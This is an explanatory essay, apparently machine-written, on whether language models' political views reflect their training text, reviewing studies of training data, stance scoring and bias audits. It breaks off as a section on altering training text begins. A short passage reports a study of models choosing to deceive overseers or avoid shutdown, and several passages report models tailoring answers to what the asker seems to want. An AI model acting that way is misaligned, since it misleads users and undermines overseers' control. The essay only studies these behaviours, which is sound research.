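# Whether language models' views reflect their training text, and how breadth of data relates to reasoning and understanding

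## How a model learns from text, and what the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers set by having the network predict passages from a huge collection of writing, most of it from the web. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer questions about taxation or euthanasia, and their answers often lean the same way however the user words the question. Here, "view" means a position that a model expresses this consistently, and implies nothing about inner belief. These systems also solve problems and discuss moral dilemmas, sometimes in the measured tone of an experienced adviser.

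Because a language model learns from text, some people conclude that its views are the views in that text. Others make the bolder claim that a model trained on more text than any person could read must have acquired mature judgement, a general ability to reason, or even understanding. How far these claims hold depends first on what training on text does to a model.

### Predicting the next token

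A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far.

During training, the network receives a stretch of text, say "The committee voted to", and computes those probabilities. The correct answer is the token that comes next in the original text. The training program then computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. The loss is 0.01 if that probability was 99%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program then shifts the network's numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the finished model computes the probabilities,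 picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

This procedure does not mark which sentences are true, wise or widely held, so the loss is computed the same way for a correct explanation and a popular misconception.

### The text and the stages of training

Developers make many choices when assembling training text, and the best public accounts of these choices come from those who release their data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Removing spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length and everything not in English left 38.8 billion, and removing copies and near-copies reduced that to 9.7 billion. Of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the final mix, 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from program code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined. The team also changed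 the web's balance of subjects. They trained many small models on different mixtures and chose the mixture they predicted would do best on their tests.

Some of the text has no human author. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence puts the machine-generated part of its training text at about 10 trillion tokens. Nearly 17% of all the training text consists of solutions to problems, with the reasoning written out.

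Developers call this first and longest stage pretraining. Most now follow it with midtraining, in which the model keeps predicting tokens, but on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and the largest K2-Horizon model's used about 1.9 trillion, after 15.1 trillion in pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

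What comes out is a base model. It continues documents, and it will answer a question only in so far as an answer is a likely continuation. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by some combination of these methods:

- Example answers. The model trains on conversations in which the assistant's replies are of the desired kind. The loss is the same as before; only the text is different.
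- Preference pairs. The model sees two replies to one request, with a mark on the better one, and training raises the probability of that reply relative to the other. A common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
- Rewards. The model writes its own reply, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Olmo 3 went through all of them in that order. For a sense of scale, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, took a model already trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text and trained it further on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

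A base model may already have some of an assistant's habits, because midtraining text can include instructions and worked reasoning, as it did for both Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon. This matters when someone compares a base model with its post-trained version and attributes the whole difference to post-training.

### Why prediction pulls a model towards its text

Suppose that many passages in the training text put the same yes-or-no question, and that 70% of them continue with "yes". Let q be the probability that the model gives to "yes". Its average loss over those passages is

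L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7, so the loss is lowest when q matches the majority's share of the passages. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both answers equal probability (q = 0.5). At q = 0.9 the loss is 0.76, because the "no" passages add so much to it.

The result holds for any number of possible answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general form, in which the average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the data's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the example, it is 0.15, the difference between 0.76 and 0.61.

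This shows where the loss is lowest, but not that a real network gets there. Real documents rarely repeat a question in the same words thousands of times, so the network has to generalise across similar passages. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a reason to expect it to come close. If a model is 70% confident on a class of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence across that class would reduce the loss, and long training should make such an easy improvement. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first, had confidence that matched their accuracy, while post-trained models were often overconfident. This is good evidence that base models track frequencies, but the questions had correct answers,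 and the result may not hold for a 70–30 split of opinion.

Models can also depart slightly from the proportions in their training text, which bears on whether prediction favours the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Exact copying would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million adjustable numbers gave it 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, and 49.3% among solutions of equal length. A false rule constructed differently did receive somewhat less probability than the correct one, for reasons Krestnikov could not establish. Training seems to slightly favour whatever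 has a learnable pattern, which a false system can also have. Moral and political outlooks are usually coherent too, so I expect prediction to preserve a popular ethical error more readily than random arithmetic mistakes.

### Why there is no single view to copy

The 70% figure may hide a division among the people who wrote the text. Suppose 60% of the documents come from group A, whose members answer "yes" 90% of the time, and 40% come from group B, whose members answer "yes" 40% of the time. The overall rate is still 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% for every writer has an average loss of 0.61. A model that infers the writer's group from the rest of the document, and uses 90% or 40% accordingly, lowers the loss to 0.46. Training therefore pushes the model to use clues about who is writing. A few words that identify the writer as a member of B will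 change the model's answer from mostly "yes" to mostly "no", and a weaker hint that makes A 90% likely will raise the probability of "yes" to 85%.

Andreas built a toy version of this situation with an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without labelling the authors. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. Setting the network's starting state to the average for the first type made it produce that type's propositions 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that such a model has no belief of its own about the disputed propositions, and that beliefs belong only to the authors it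 imitates.

Real assistants have a default speaker. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, asking an assistant for its opinion means asking one character, whose opinion may differ from the average opinion in the text.

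The output also depends on how the program picks tokens. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. If the program samples from the probabilities, it outputs "yes" about 70 times in 100. If it always takes the most likely token, it outputs "yes" every time.

Post-trained models can collapse like this even when the program samples. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. It gave the first answer in all 200 separate calls, yet described the 70–30 distribution correctly when asked. The proportion came from the instructions, so the result is weak evidence about proportions that a model has picked up from text. But it shows that a model's repeated answers are a poor guide to the information it holds.

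### What "reflect" can mean

In the two-group example, "the model reflects its text" can mean at least three things. The model may favour "yes" because most of the answers in the text are "yes". It may reproduce the text's proportions, 70% "yes" to 30% "no". Or it may match the text's rate of "yes" for each group of speakers, 90% for A and 40% for B.

A model can get some of these right and others wrong. If it always says "yes", it gets the direction right but the proportions wrong. Favouring the majority by a wider margin than the text does is called amplification. If it says "yes" 70% of the time to everyone, it gets the proportions right but ignores the speaker. A model can also imitate both groups perfectly and still take the wrong direction when it has no cue, if post-training has given it a default character who talks like a member of B.

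In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found a split of this kind in real models. They asked three base models and their post-trained counterparts 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew survey. Each model answered as an interviewee, sometimes as a member of a particular group such as Democrats or Republicans. The base models' answers were closer to the public's proportions in every comparison, but still not very close. On one of the two measures, they were closer than an even spread over the options in only 11 of 21 cases. The base models shrank differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them, so an assistant can get the direction of a disagreement right but exaggerate how far apart the two sides are.

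They compared models with the public, however, and the public did not write the training text. People who answer surveys differ from people who write web pages, and filtering the text widens the gap. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, cite C4, a well-known web collection whose filter against harmful content also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. A model could reflect such a collection accurately and still look badly skewed compared with a survey. We can only tell whether a model departed from its training text by comparing it with that text.

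### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that a model's views come from its training text is causal, so the natural test is to change the text. Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. They asked the models what an AI assistant would do in scenarios where it could misbehave, such as by deceiving its overseers or avoiding being shut down. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the text, cut that rate to 9% on questions the documents covered. Adding a similar quantity about badly behaved systems raised it to 51%.

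That is strong evidence that text shapes how a model behaves in such tests. It doesn't show that reading improves judgement, since the same mechanism made the model behave both better and worse. A model that chose well after reading about good choices may have weighed the considerations, or it may have predicted what the assistant in such a story would do.

The case for mature judgement rests instead on the range of identities a model can represent. Murray-Rust and colleagues quote the author Neuman, who holds that models contain "representations of many social identities without personally inhabiting any one of them" and so offer a moral standpoint that no individual has. They reply that these identities are a particular sample, which particular people filtered and tuned. In the two-group example, a model can also speak for both A and B, but the loss doesn't require it to weigh their positions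 against each other or find out which is better supported. Andreas's third type of author, who believes everything in both sets, has the broadest but least coherent outlook in the encyclopedia. Stronger evidence that models reproduce their text also makes a wise answer harder to interpret, because a wise person may have written it.

The training loss gives an argument that predicting text can teach a model to reason. Marks and colleagues point out that predicting the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the method of multiplication. But memorization also lowers the loss when the problem, or a close relative, is already in the text. Reasoning here means reaching an answer by steps that still work when the problem is new or altered, so a good score on familiar problems cannot establish it. Understanding is even harder to establish, because people disagree about what would count as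 having it. Neither ability would show whether a model is morally mature, because a model that can carry out long proofs might still give immature advice, and one that fails at proofs might copy good advice.

People who make the argument about reasoning also tend to confuse the size of a text collection with its breadth. Size is the number of tokens, and breadth is the range of subjects, contexts, sources and methods they cover. Duplicating every document doubles the size without adding breadth, while removing copies from Olmo 3's web pages cut the number of documents by three quarters with little loss of variety.

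The K2 Team had to address the difference directly, because machine-generated text easily falls into a few repetitive patterns. They varied many features of their prompts independently, which gave about 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone, and then checked the resulting text with a compression program. Repetitive text compresses more than varied text, and theirs compressed about as much as natural web pages and code. Compression is a useful check for repetition, but it doesn't measure whether a collection contains many ways of arguing or many outlooks on life.

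In practice, the quantity and variety of training text usually grow together, and new text often includes worked reasoning. If a model improves after its developers add a trillion tokens of varied text, the gain may come from the quantity, the variety, or the worked reasoning. To test the effect of breadth, researchers need to change how varied the text is while keeping the number of tokens and the share of worked reasoning fixed.

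## Measuring a model's views and comparing them with its training text

Researchers first measured language models' views by giving them opinion polls. OpinionQA, a test that Santurkar and colleagues published in 2023, used questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and compared the distribution of a model's answers with that of the respondents' answers. It measured the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where each movement is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps. Suppose 50% of the public agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 30% disagree, while the model's answers are 80% agree, 10% neutral and 10% disagree. Turning the public's answers into the model's requires moving 10% by one step and 20% by two, a distance of 0.5. The largest possible distance on this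 scale is 2, so the normalised distance is 0.25.

Leading models' answers were closer to those of educated, liberal Americans than to those of the general public, according to the summary in Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). Finding out whether the models' training text leaned the same way requires measuring the text itself, which few developers release.

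Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political views of three open models and the political content of their training data. They chose the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B, whose training collections do not overlap, so that a lean common to all three could not come from the same documents.

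### Scoring the model's answers

Ceron and colleagues started with 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These applications are websites that match voters with parties. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. Each statement relates to one or more of eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration.

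A single wording could produce a fluke result, so the researchers wrote each statement in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combined each version with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination. This gave 2,160 answers per statement (6 × 12 × 30), or about 516,000 per model.

For each issue, they averaged the answers into a stance score:

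Stance = (1/n) Σ aⱼrⱼ.

Here n is the number of statements on the issue that the model answered. The response rⱼ runs from −1, if the model always disagrees with statement j, to 1, if it always agrees. aⱼ is positive if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and negative if agreeing opposes it. If a model agrees with free childcare in 75% of its valid answers and disagrees in 25%, rⱼ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Free childcare expands the welfare state, so this statement moves the model's welfare score towards 0.5.

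A model will score near zero on an issue if it answers every statement at random, but also if it firmly supports half the proposals and firmly opposes the other half. Only the scores for individual statements can distinguish these two cases.

The negated and reversed versions reduce the error caused by a model that agrees with everything, but they don't remove it. If all six versions count equally, such a model scores (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 on a statement. It would score zero if three versions ran in each direction.

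### Scoring the text

Trillions of tokens are too many to label, so Ceron and colleagues drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the collection used for Olmo 3's pretraining, and 200,000 from most of the other collections. They left out code, mathematics and documents that were not in English. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" covering all documents with no political content.

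In every collection, more than 93% of the documents were neutral, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones. The last column of this table gives the correlation between the text's stances and the model's, with its 95% interval.

| Collection | Used for | Left | Right | Ratio | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
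| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |

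These ratios depend on how well the labelling works. On 2,923 American news articles with human labels, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a smaller set of web documents, they found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Both gaps suggest that the table understates the share of left-leaning text.

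The labelling models also wrongly labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. Their error rate on ordinary neutral web pages must be far lower, because they labelled only 4.5% to 6.2% of all documents in the pretraining collections as left or right, but the validation did not measure it. Even a 1% error rate would mean that nearly a fifth of the documents labelled left or right were neutral.

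Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance against the documents' sources. Among documents from 94 news outlets of known leaning, left-leaning outlets supplied 86% in RefinedWeb, 85% in Dolma 3 and 80% in Dolmino 3. This supports the direction of the imbalance, but the check was not fully independent. It counted only documents that the labelling models had already classified as left or right, and 74 of the 94 outlets lean left.

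To compare text with model issue by issue, they needed a finer label than left or right. They had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, decide whether a document supported or opposed each of the eight policies. The score for a policy is then

(S − O)/(S + O),

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported expanded environmental protection and 217 opposed it. The score is (839 − 217)/(839 + 217) = 622/1,056 = 0.59, which corresponds to 79% support among documents that took a side. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.54 to 0.64.

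The same calculation for all eight policies in RefinedWeb gives:

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Expanded social welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
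| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

These scores are more reliable on some topics than on others. When two people labelled 200 documents by hand, their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.89 on the environment but only 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. GPT-5.4 mini's precision, the share of its labels that matched the human ones, averaged 78% and fell to 69% on law and order. The score also counts a long book and a short comment equally, although the book contributes far more tokens to the training loss.

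### What eight issues can establish

Ceron and colleagues compared the two sets of scores using the Pearson correlation (r), which measures how closely pairs of numbers fit a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average across seven pairings of a model with a collection was 0.88. Six of the correlations were statistically significant, but Pythia's, at 0.66, was not. Five of the seven pairings are stages of Olmo 3, so the study offers independent evidence from three base models, and the evidence from Pythia is inconclusive.

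Each correlation also rests on only eight points, one per policy, so the intervals are wide. Falcon2's interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be moderate or almost perfect. The hundreds of thousands of answers and documents make each point more precise but don't increase the number of points.

The eight points are also less varied than they look. In RefinedWeb, the four policies that political scientists code as left-wing all have positive scores, and the four that they code as right-wing all have negative scores. A model that scored 1 on every left-wing policy and −1 on every right-wing policy would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores in the table, slightly higher than Falcon2's 0.88. We would therefore see a correlation as high as Falcon2's even if the model had learned only which side to take from its training text.

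A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores match. If a text scores −0.4, 0 and 0.4 on three policies and a model scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the correlation is exactly 1, although the model supports the first policy and the text opposes it. Ceron and colleagues compared the direction of the scores separately. They found that most models favoured the same policies as their text, but Pythia slightly supported restrictive migration policy, which all the collections opposed.

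Another difficulty is that the collections resemble each other. The four used for pretraining and midtraining had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and RefinedWeb and the Pile reached 0.997. Falcon2 trained on RefinedWeb and not on the Pile, but because the two are so similar, its correlation with the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91. The method would therefore give almost the same result with the wrong training text. It can show that Falcon2's views resemble those of English web text in general, but not that they came from RefinedWeb in particular.

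The remaining finding is that these models and their training text lean the same way on most issues. This is informative because the result could have been different, but it supports only the first of the three meanings of "reflect" in the previous section. Experiments that change the training text are needed to test whether it caused the models' lean.

The comparison of training stages has the same limits. Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way on each issue as its post-trained versions, though less firmly. A smaller share of documents had political content in post-training (2.5%) than in pretraining (5.4%), but that content was more one-sided. The example answers took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, and the preference pairs did so on three. The correlation between model and text was 0.91 for the base model and its midtraining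 text, and rose only to 0.96 after training on example answers. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already established the match between model and text.

The base model's answers support the claim that the model already leaned this way before post-training, but they don't show how much of the final assistant's view came from each stage. The pretraining and post-training texts lean the same way, so the views of an assistant whose politics came entirely from post-training would also correlate well with the pretraining text. The rise in correlation from 0.91 (interval 0.59 to 0.98) to 0.96 (interval 0.80 to 0.99) could also be chance.

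### Is the text a better match than the public?

A more demanding test is whether a model's answers are closer to its training text than to some other plausible source, such as public opinion. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An earlier survey had collected the opinions of between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans on each case. In a case about whether states could ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, 54% of respondents sided with the Court (77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats).

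Xu and colleagues asked eight post-trained models the same questions, sampling 30 answers per case across six wordings. To measure the views in the text, they searched five large collections for keywords linked to each case. For a case about lethal injection, the search found 206 documents in Dolma, the collection used to train the first OLMo models. Meta's Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5.

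The two OLMo models, the only ones known to have trained on exactly the collection examined, had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with it. Most of the eight models had no significant correlation with the surveyed public. But two correlations may not reliably differ even when only one of them is significant, especially when both involve the same model's answers. Xu and colleagues therefore used the Williams test, which compares two correlations that share a variable. On this test, both OLMo models and OpenAI's GPT-4o were significantly closer to several of the text collections than to the human groups. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with a collection called RedPajama and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, but the difference was not significant.

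This is better evidence than a correlation with the text alone, because it uses 32 data points instead of eight and tests a rival explanation. The correlation is also weaker than the one Ceron and colleagues found. Squaring 0.63 gives 0.40, so the text's stances account for about 40% of the variation in the OLMo model's answers across cases.

The GPT-4o result is a reason for caution because the model's answers resembled public collections that may not have been in its training text, which OpenAI has not disclosed. This again suggests that the method detects a resemblance to web text in general. Searching for documents by keyword adds some uncertainty too, although leaving out a fifth of the documents at a time made no significant difference. Llama's ratings were also imperfect, with a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings on the 80 documents that people also rated.

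### Why audits of the same companies' models disagree

Outsiders can measure the views of the leading commercial models but not their training text, which is secret. Recent audits of those views have reached strikingly different results.

The Washington Post published the most widely reported test in June 2026. It asked six models political questions and sorted each answer by whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, 17% presented both sides and 3% contained only right-leaning arguments. Anthropic's Claude gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Google's Gemini gave only left-leaning arguments in 7% and both sides in 93%. Answers from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company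 xAI, were the most spread out, with 40% containing only left-leaning arguments, 27% presenting both sides and 33% containing only right-leaning arguments.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* also reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", did so in half its answers. GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer once, and if one answer is 3% of the total, the test had about 30 questions. With so few, Claude's 43% could easily have been 35% or 50% on another set. The Decoder also notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer may follow the evidence.

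A much larger test four months later had a milder result. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues in Swedish politics. Across about 148,000 texts, most models ended up near the middle of the Swedish party system. GPT, the most one-sided model in the Post's test, stood out for writing mostly neutral and balanced texts. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

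The two tests differ in country, task, scoring and possibly model version, so they don't directly contradict each other. A Swedish centrist might also look left-wing in America. But *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) shows that the kind of question can make this much difference within one country. Barmettler first gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in for voters. The models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Most of these models agreed most with the centre. On average, they were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums.

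Part of this gap may come from the answer format, since the questionnaire had four options and the referendums only two. Barmettler accepts that the format could affect the size of the changes but argues that it cannot explain their direction. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote, though a comparison of eight models could only have detected a strong link.

In the referendums, Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, including 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. A left–right score based only on the progressive proposals would have labelled it conservative, although it rejected nearly every change. Balanced wording guards against this error and against misreading a model that agrees with everything.

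### How the question and the asker change the answer

Researchers disagree about how much a prompt's wording affects a model's measured views. Barmettler cites Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that models' results on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, vary widely with the prompt. He also cites Sakhawat and colleagues (2026), who found that the choice of model accounted for over 90% of the variation in results and phrasing for under 2%. Both findings can be true for different prompts and models. The second suggests that rankings of models are more reliable than the measured position of any one model, but comparing a model's views with its training text requires that position.

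Making a model pick from fixed options can also create a view, because a model that would otherwise have set out both sides has to take one. Xu and colleagues note that models may respond differently in open conversation. Fixed options give clear numbers for comparing a model with text, but few users talk to an assistant that way.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the purpose of a request affects the views a model expresses more than its wording does. The researchers asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. Sometimes they asked the question alone, and sometimes as part of a request to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They did not ask the models to play a different character.

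Trhlik and colleagues then compared each pair of contexts for every model and trait, and the models' choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. On subjective traits, the gap between the average ranks of rich and poor countries (the Global North and South) changed by 1.9 positions out of 15 from context to context, compared with 0.4 on factual traits. Models tended to show a stronger preference for the Global North when given the bare question, which most audits use, than in the other contexts.

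Models' answers also depend on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six leading models the 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the prompt presented the asker as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

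Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the shift was so much larger in one direction because the models already answer as if the asker leans left. In a follow-up, the models described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. In a separate test, they picked the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted in 75% of cases. Introducing the asker as a university researcher barely changed the models' own answers, which fits this explanation.

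They also point out that the models that started furthest left moved the most to the right. This is weaker support than it may seem, because a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same end point, whatever causes the move.

We would expect these results from a system that learned to infer a speaker or an audience from context, as in the two-group example in the previous section. They make it harder to compare a model with its training text as a whole, because the default prompt measures the model's answer to one presumed asker, while the training text was written for many kinds of reader. A single stance score would not show, for example, whether the model's answers to a conservative closely match conservative web text.

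### Missing answers

A stance score leaves out the questions a model did not answer, which may not be a random sample. Ceron and colleagues attribute Pythia's inconclusive result to its many invalid answers. Pythia is a base model, so it may continue a policy statement without saying whether it agrees. Suppose a model gives 1,000 usable answers out of 2,160 and 800 of them are "agree". Its score of 0.6 looks firm, but if the instructions that got answers also encouraged agreement, the score is little guide to the other 1,160 attempts. Measurements are therefore weakest for base models, which would be the most useful for studying the text's effect.

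Missing answers from assistants are usually refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to vote 98% of the time in Barmettler's main referendum condition, so he had to drop it from the analysis.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) treats refusal as a result in its own right. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which a simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political position in small talk, then asked for the assistant's view. When asked about abortion, GPT-5.5 answered and moved towards every user's position, while Google's open model Gemma refused to answer any user. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and other users almost never. Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

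An average would have hidden most of this. Timoneda gives the example of a 0-to-10 scale for how far abortion should be legal, with refusals scored as 5. An assistant that always refuses, one that always gives a balanced answer and one that tells each user what they want to hear can all average 5.

The assistants also moved towards the user on a harmless control question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Since they can agree with users, their refusal to do so on abortion looks like the developer's policy. Such a refusal is weak evidence about what the model learned in pretraining, because the text may have given it a clear tendency that later training or a filter now keeps out of its answers.

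### When one language model grades another

Most of these studies use language models as graders, and a grader may share the leaning it is supposed to measure. A grader that treats left-leaning assumptions as normal would label many left-leaning texts neutral. This could explain why Ceron and colleagues' labelling models missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. If so, the real imbalance in the text is larger than they report. Another possible explanation is that left-leaning news articles are less explicit about their politics.

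The risk is greatest when the model that rates the documents is also being tested. Llama 3 70B rated the documents for Xu and colleagues and was one of the eight models they tested. If it read an ambiguous document as agreeing with its own position, its answers would appear to match the text more closely than they do. The OLMo results don't have this problem, although two models with similar training could still make similar mistakes. Ceron and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting the tested model's agreement and disagreement directly, so a grader's leaning can affect only the text's score.

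Human labels are the main safeguard against political bias in graders, as long as researchers report errors separately for left and right. Overall accuracy would not show whether a grader misses one side more often. Researchers can also use graders that lean in different directions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, chose its graders partly for that reason. It paired models such as Claude, which tends to lean left of centre, with Grok, whose leaning is unclear because the evidence is mixed. If graders with different leanings give the same ratio of left to right, a shared political bias is less likely to explain it.

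### Direction without spread

A model can lean the same way as its training text and still lose much of the text's variety. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, looked for this loss in three open model families (OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo). They took openings of three to five tokens from the training text, had the models continue them for two to four tokens, and compared the results with the text's own continuations.

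Wu and Farnia's measure builds on entropy, which is high when many outcomes are possible and none dominates. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of outcomes. A 70–30 split between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 0.61 and an effective number of 1.84. A 90–10 split has an effective number of 1.38, and a model that always says "yes" has 1, although "yes" is the majority answer in all three cases. Their version of entropy treats similar texts as partly the same and subtracts the variety that comes from the openings themselves.

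When the program sampled directly from the model's probabilities, the effective number for OLMo fell from 339 in the training text to 297 in the output, a 12% loss of variety. Pythia and GPT-Neo lost about 8%. When the program always took the most likely token, all three lost between 31% and 35%. So the way a program picks tokens causes much of the narrowing, but some of it is in the models' probabilities.

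However, the variety missing from a few tokens could consist of rare names and unusual phrasing, with no effect on the balance between political positions. Barmettler's results hint that models' political views also lack variety. On the Swiss questionnaire, 19 leading models agreed with one another more than politicians of the same party did, with an average score of 92.3 out of 100 against 88.6. But the models were post-trained assistants, and he took each one's most likely answer, so the post-training or his method could explain the uniformity instead.

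Stance scores cannot establish whether a model's views reflect its training text. A model that agrees 80% of the time with every environmental proposal scores 0.6, and so does a model that always agrees with 80% of the proposals and always disagrees with the rest. Only the first resembles a collection in which people disagree about each proposal. The text's score also comes from documents about broad issues, while the model's comes from specific statements, so a model score of 0.9 and a text score of 0.6 do not by themselves prove that the model amplifies the text's views. To test for amplification, researchers would have to find enough documents about a single proposal, count how many support it, and compare that share with how often the base model supports the same proposal when asked repeatedly.

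## Changing the training text to see whether the views change

Ceron and colleagues found that models' views matched their training text, but later training could have produced the same lean. To test whether the text caused the views, researchers have to change the text and see whether the views change too.

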